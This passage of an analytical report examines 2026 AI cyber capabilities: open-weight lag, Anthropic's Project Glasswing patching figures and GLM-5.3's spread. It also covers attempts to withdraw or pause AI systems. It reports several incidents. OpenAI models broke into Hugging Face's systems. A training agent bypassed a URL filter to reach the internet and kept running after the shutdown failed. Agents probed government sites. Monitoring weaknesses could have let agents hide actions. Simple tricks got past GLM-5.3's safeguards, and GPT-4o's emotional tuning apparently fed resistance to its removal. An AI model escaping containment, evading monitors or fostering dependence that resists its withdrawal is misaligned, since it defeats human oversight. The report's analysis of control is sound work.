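Bernardi and colleagues sort the ways of using this time into avoidance, defence and remedy. In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through agreements between countries to track and prosecute the attackers. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for instance because the grid's operators find and repair flaws in their software and warn one another about intrusions. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, as when a hospital has backup power or a city has practised restarting its grid.

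To choose among these measures, a society has to repeat three steps. First, it identifies and assesses the risk, perhaps by testing whether a new model can break into a simulated control system. Second, it compares possible responses, such as replacing old equipment or buying more generators. Third, it carries out the best of them and measures the result, perhaps with a mock attack. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating these steps. They add that knowledge may not lead to action, since societies took decades to reduce smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

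Remedies have an advantage when time is short. A software patch is a small update that usually repairs one flaw, which somebody has to find first, while a hospital's generator works whichever flaw the attackers used. In Collingridge's terms, spending on generators is less sensitive to error, because generators help even if the defenders were wrong about where the attack would come from.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

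The best measurements of the buffer concern hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from November 2025.

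CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.2 was similar in hacking ability to a model from February, though its overall abilities were closer to a December model's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in hacking ability at 6-7 months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, using an index that the research group Epoch AI built from many hacking benchmarks.

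These figures describe the usual lag, which may not hold after a sudden jump. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict how soon open models would match them. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Its biggest advance was in writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack.

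### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had anything comparable. The programme closely follows Toner's advice to restrict access temporarily and use the time for defence.

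Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Flaws were still hard to fix even though they had become easy to find. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source programs, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. A reviewer has to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. The maintainers then have to design, test and release a patch, and users have to install it. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 but not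 yet reported them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Companies repairing their own code fixed flaws faster. In three weeks, business customers used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These companies had paid staff and did not need to persuade an outside volunteer to do the work.

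On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other AI companies will have similar models within six to twelve months. It also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, roughly a thousand times as many as the programme had reached. The limits on access that kept the model from attackers also left most of the people who had to prepare without it.

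### How the capability spread

The restriction was never complete, since GPT-5.5 had made a similar jump in the same month. Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June two security companies found GLM-5.2 as good as leading American models at discovering flaws. Researchers at one of the companies suspected that Z.ai had trained it on American models' answers, which would be a cheap way to catch up. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

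Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and at first gave it only to selected security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two newer American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of finding known flaws, but trailed both at writing exploits. A week later Anthropic opened Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to more defenders through its security product, and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)).

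By mid-September GLM-5.3's weights were public. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had its own restriction to justify, but outside testers also found the model strong. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 complex attacks, and that it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though the leading models did better. GLM-5.3 probably came close to Mythos Preview but didn't equal it in everything.

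The buffer therefore lasted a little over five months. Anthropic's June forecast had implied that it would last until December at the earliest. The forecast was about "many" companies and this was only one, so the forecast may still prove right, but a hospital that planned around it would have had almost three months less to prepare than it expected.

### How many flaws defenders fixed in time

Anthropic publishes running totals for its work on open-source software. Openwall (2026) preserves the figures for 22 May, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) gives those for early September, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

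| Date in 2026 | Suspected flaws | Flaws patched | Who had a comparable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | Glasswing partners and a few developers |
| Early September | 26,153 | 421 | Z.ai was publishing, or about to publish, GLM-5.3 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 629 | Anyone with enough computing power to run GLM-5.3 |

So maintainers had patched roughly 400 flaws by the time a similar capability became public. In May, Anthropic had estimated that the findings from its scans up to then would prove to include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Even if all 421 patches fixed serious flaws, they fixed about one in nine of that estimated total.

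Maintainers had received 5,087 reports by November and had released patches for 629 flaws, or about 12%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes the record look worse, counting only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings and calling the result a staggering failure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis that gives the figure of 629, points out that the 217 are only the flaws that Anthropic's public ledger lists as "fixed". The 37,966 findings also include every suspicion the models produced before anyone checked it.

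Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also takes the many duplicates as a sign that other people had found the same flaws first, but that reading doesn't fit Anthropic's definition.

The trend is still discouraging. Between May and November, Anthropic's count of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, while maintainers patched about three a day. The number left unpatched rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some of those reports will turn out to be wrong or trivial, and many arrived only in October, when Anthropic began offering scans to any open-source project that asked. But users may not have installed the patches that maintainers have released, and Anthropic does not count installations.

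These totals exclude the flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix a flaw without telling anyone, and those fixes may protect more people than all the open-source patches combined.

### What the hurry cost

Nobody has added up the work all this patching takes, but there are figures for some projects. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that Firefox's 271 fixes took more than 100 developers roughly two months. If they had done nothing else in that time, each fix would have taken about three weeks of one person's work. Pancake maintains radare2, a free tool for analysing software, largely alone and as a hobby. He asked Anthropic to scan it and received 372 reports two weeks later. He found no false alarms, and his project's rules called for fixing and disclosing every known flaw within 24 hours.

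Other maintainers spent time on false alarms. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a tool that transfers data over the internet, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as minor, and had nine still to assess. Since late October, they have accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because they were receiving too many.

Anthropic advised organisations to spend less time testing patches before installing them. This fixes vulnerabilities sooner, but a hospital that tests an update for a day instead of a week is more likely to install one that breaks something. Anthropic also recommended basic precautions that help even when a patch is late, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

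### Whether five months was enough

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from the start. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence of much change. A run of critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab, followed in what people began to call "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it.

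Black October is weak evidence of harm, because a disclosure only reports a flaw, often so that others can repair it. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects many more disclosures involving several organisations at once, now that people are using AI to search the same basic code. The number of attacks would be better evidence, and so far it is low. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two. Defenders may have patched the others in time, the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or attacks may have gone unnoticed so far.

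Mozilla had plenty of developers and early access to Mythos Preview, but one experiment suggests that Firefox still had exploitable flaws after Mozilla shipped its 271 fixes. Lambert recounts that Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a public model, to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it, though an attacker would still have had to lure people to the site.

On this evidence, five months was long enough for well-staffed companies to fix many flaws, but too short for volunteers. The software industry usually gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public, so a maintainer who received a report after 19 June could have been on schedule and still had an unfixed flaw in mid-September. Narayanan hopes that defences will strengthen gradually as AI improves. Those defences also depend on volunteer maintainers, because large companies build their products on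 open-source code.

The next buffer may be harder to use because AI is improving at the fast pace that Toner worried about. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. If abilities double about every five months and open models follow about five months behind, defenders will face a new generation of attacks just as the previous one becomes available to everyone.

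Better data could show whether Glasswing's head start worked. Researchers could run GLM-5.3 on the April and September versions of important programs and count the serious flaws it finds in each. A large drop would mean that defenders had removed most of the flaws that attackers could now find. Surveys of computers in use could show how many have the patches, and Glasswing's partners could publish how many flaws they have fixed without describing any of them.

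Investigators could also check whether defenders already knew about the flaws used in real break-ins, because Anthropic's ledger records a dated digital fingerprint of each finding before the details become public. If attackers mostly use flaws that were in the ledger before September, defenders knew about them but ran out of time to fix them. A longer buffer spent on the same patching might not have helped much if most attacks rely on flaws that nobody at Anthropic had found.

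## Whether AI already in use can still be changed or withdrawn

Patching software doesn't remove the AI that finds its flaws. Companies and governments can also try to withdraw an AI system, and several have tried since August 2025. Their attempts directly test the control problem, because people already relied on some of these systems.

### OpenAI's two attempts to remove GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and took it away from most users. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model.

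Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest over the loss of GPT-4o. About 13% described relying on the model for work, and one user called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". About 27% described being attached to it as a companion. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of why people objected than of how many did. Lai thinks OpenAI turned private complaints into a collective protest by leaving users no choice, but the study can show only that language about having no choice and language of collective protest tended to appear together.

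OpenAI tried again six months later. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice, and on 13 February it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. In the meantime it had improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust their warmth, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. (If that figure counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates the model's popularity among the paying customers for whom OpenAI had restored it.)

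The second protest was larger than the first. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag and found that activity peaked around the final retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% argued that nothing else was equivalent. Only about 2% of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. OpenAI had greatly reduced the number of people the retirement would affect, but those who remained still objected strongly.

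Some of them called the newer models "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared the models clinically and concluded that the difference was not in their empathy. It also mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. In that case, a protest may be a symptom of the model's harm as well as a drawback of withdrawing it. OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

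OpenAI also changed GPT-4o while it was in use. In April 2025 it reversed an update that had made the model too flattering. That September it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Switching models this way was more precise than withdrawing GPT-4o, but no more popular. Wu counted 4,540 posts mainly about such interventions and 3,861 about how OpenAI handled the model's removal and replacement.

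The retirement of GPT-4o was also incomplete. OpenAI withdrew the version that ChatGPT had used, but software developers could still use an earlier version, from November 2024, through OpenAI's programming interface. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who were making their own replacements days before the deadline.

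### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 mainly affected its own research, so few customers had to give anything up. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company stopped research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. A two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

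Some of the cost, such as monitoring, continues after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it monitors.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join the August pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had argued only days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI did not stop for long. On 1 September, two weeks after announcing the pause, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the critical level of hacking ability, and described the safeguards it would use when releasing the model.

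The September pause began with another escape. An AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but on 20 September it found a gap in the filter on web address lookups and used it to reach a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

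OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. To test its repairs, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found more flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training without internet access on 1 October (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI had said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

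In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system of the same name for stopping research models. When staff or a monitoring system decide to stop a job, they send its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job this way takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, every job that depends on it loses permission until the system is working again.

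Thirty-five seconds is much faster than two and a half hours, but the delay is measured only from the decision to stop. Under OpenAI's August rules, monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If nothing stops the job automatically, a dangerous model could run for about an hour. In September the whole process took about two hours and 45 minutes.

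All of this depends on the monitors detecting the problem. Reuters also reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

### The order that took two Claude models offline

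On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, use its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not exclude only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that day. Anthropic had widely released Fable 5 only that week, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), so customers had had little time to build anything around it.

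The law firm Mayer Brown explains the order in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities. On 26 June the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored it to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The order was meant to keep the model from attackers, but it had also cut off these organisations for two weeks.

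The department ended the order on 30 June, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes had satisfied officials. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government had not published the original order. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Anthropic had fixed a dangerous fault or the government had overreacted, which makes it hard to learn from the episode.

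The order's legal basis was also uncertain. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. A bill then before Congress would have given the department the power it was already claiming. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Anthropic complied within hours although it disagreed. It said the government should be able to block unsafe AI, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. A company that fought a similar order in court might keep its model online longer, so the speed of this withdrawal partly reflects Anthropic's cooperation.

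### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has also tried to end its own use of Claude. In February 2026 it prohibited federal agencies from using any Anthropic products, according to Leodex's *Trump administration freezes Anthropic's frontier AI models over export controls*. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions.

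This attempt has lasted much longer than the June order, and Anthropic has challenged it in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

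The majority judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. OpenAI relied on the same kind of ability when it reversed the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. A developer that can correct a model remotely can also weaken it or switch it off, which is alarming to an army that depends on it. Customers with this worry have a reason to prefer models that they run themselves and that no supplier can withdraw.

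The designation doesn't require the military to use less AI, because the military can buy another company's model. If the replacement comes with fewer conditions, the military could use AI for more purposes than Anthropic would have allowed.

### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI and Anthropic could withdraw their models because the models ran on computers they controlled. Z.ai doesn't have that control over GLM-5.3, whose weights have been public since September. If the Chinese government ordered Z.ai to withdraw the model, the company could close its own service, websites could delete the files, and cloud companies could stop renting out access. Many ordinary users would then lose the model because they lack the computing power to run it themselves, but anyone with a copy and enough computers could keep using it.

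Even a very successful recall would leave some copies. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9% of them delete it. Ten copies remain, and any one of their owners could put the files online again. Criminals would also be the least likely to delete their copies.

People may gradually stop using an old open model because better ones come out, as they did with GPT-2. But the old model is still dangerous as long as it can do harm that society hasn't learned to resist. If a copy of GLM-5.3 can find a flaw in a hospital's software today, it can find the same flaw in five years if the hospital hasn't repaired it.

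If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, people who valued the model as a companion could have kept using it whatever the company decided. A regulator who thought it encouraged unhealthy dependence would then have had no way to withdraw it.

### Control cost and response time compared

| Attempt | Response time | Control cost | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First removal of GPT-4o | Immediate | Protests, including from paying customers | About a day |
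| Retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Six months after the first removal | Improvements to newer models and a larger protest | Permanent, though developers kept an older version |
| OpenAI's August pause | Within weeks of the July break-in | Research delays and continuing monitoring costs | Two weeks, but longer for the largest training run |
| OpenAI's September pause | Under three hours for the first run, longer for the rest | Research delays and more security work | Until 1 October |
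| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hours | All users lost both models, including defenders | 18 days |
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Still in dispute after months | Litigation and the work of replacing Claude | Still in force in mid-November |
| Recall of an open-weight model | Never complete | Finding and deleting every copy | Until someone republishes it |

Most of these attempts took far less time than the 26 months between the first death and California's chatbot law. In the quickest cases, one organisation could act without first agreeing a rule with anyone else, much as California's motor vehicle regulator did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

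OpenAI removed GPT-4o overnight and had to bring it back. It later removed the model permanently, after giving most users time to move to something else. A developer can therefore make a model easier to withdraw by first improving the replacement and giving notice. Six months of preparation is reasonable if the model is merely out of date, but too long if it has begun breaking into other companies' computers.

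### Shareholders and voters

Withdrawing a model may become harder as more people invest in the company that makes it. Anthropic was privately owned when it obeyed the June order. On 19 November it went public in the largest initial public offering on record, selling about $81 billion of shares, and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). By 4 December its shares were about 45% above their offer price (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026), which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. At that value, an order that lowered the share price by a tenth would cost investors more than $200 billion.

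Officials might hesitate to cause such a loss, especially if pension funds shared in it. But a company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about its risks. In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The listing therefore helps with the knowledge problem, even if it makes control more expensive. Nobody has tried to withdraw one of Anthropic's models since the company was listed.

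Callander feared that a rich AI industry would use its money to block regulation. The industry's campaign groups spent money on the November 2026 midterms, but with poor results. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), groups favouring AI safety did well and strong AI legislation has become much more likely.

This is good evidence that money alone did not protect the industry, but it doesn't show that voters demanded control of AI. Transformer found that AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so some industry-backed candidates may have lost for unrelated reasons. A strong law would still need President Trump's signature. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, the month the Democrats take control, most of its measures would not apply until mid-2028.

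### Replacing a model and relying less on AI

None of these attempts was meant to reduce society's use of AI. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, most of its users had already moved to GPT-5.2. When Anthropic switched off its two newest models, customers could turn to older ones or to a competitor. These substitutes made each withdrawal less disruptive, but they also kept people relying on AI.

Giving up AI altogether could be far more disruptive than many small withdrawals combined. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 firms are divided equally among five models. Switching to another model takes a firm three days, while learning to work without AI takes 100. If a regulator withdraws one model, 200 firms lose three days each, or 600 days in total. If it withdraws all five, 1,000 firms lose 100 days each, or 100,000 days, about 167 times as many.

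A regulator might face that choice if every leading model had the same dangerous flaw. The problem reported in June, however, was a way to bypass the safeguards of one company's models.

These cases give considerable support to the view that AI is still controllable. The US government got two of the world's most advanced models taken offline within hours, and OpenAI twice interrupted its most important research although no law required it to. A halt shouldn't be criticized for being short if the people responsible used it to fix the fault. OpenAI's September pause seems to meet that standard, since the company closed the gap, looked for others and built a faster way to stop its models. If most of AI's harms come from particular models, the ability to replace those models quickly may be nearly all the control society needs.

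People who think AI is already entrenched can point out that the company or department that ordered each halt also decided when it was safe to resume. All of these organizations wanted to keep developing or using AI. OpenAI was preparing to release Astra two weeks after announcing that it had slowed down, and the Commerce Department lifted its order without making clear what had changed. Replacing a model also does nothing about harms common to all models, such as the insurance assessors' loss of skill.

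The cases support the first view for individual models that run on a developer's own computers. They are much weaker evidence about society's reliance on AI in general, because nobody tried to reduce it. The June order came closest to a natural experiment, and researchers could still ask Anthropic's customers whether they switched models, did the work themselves or waited. But Fable 5 had been widely available for less than a week, so researchers would learn little from their answers about how people would give up a system they had used for years.
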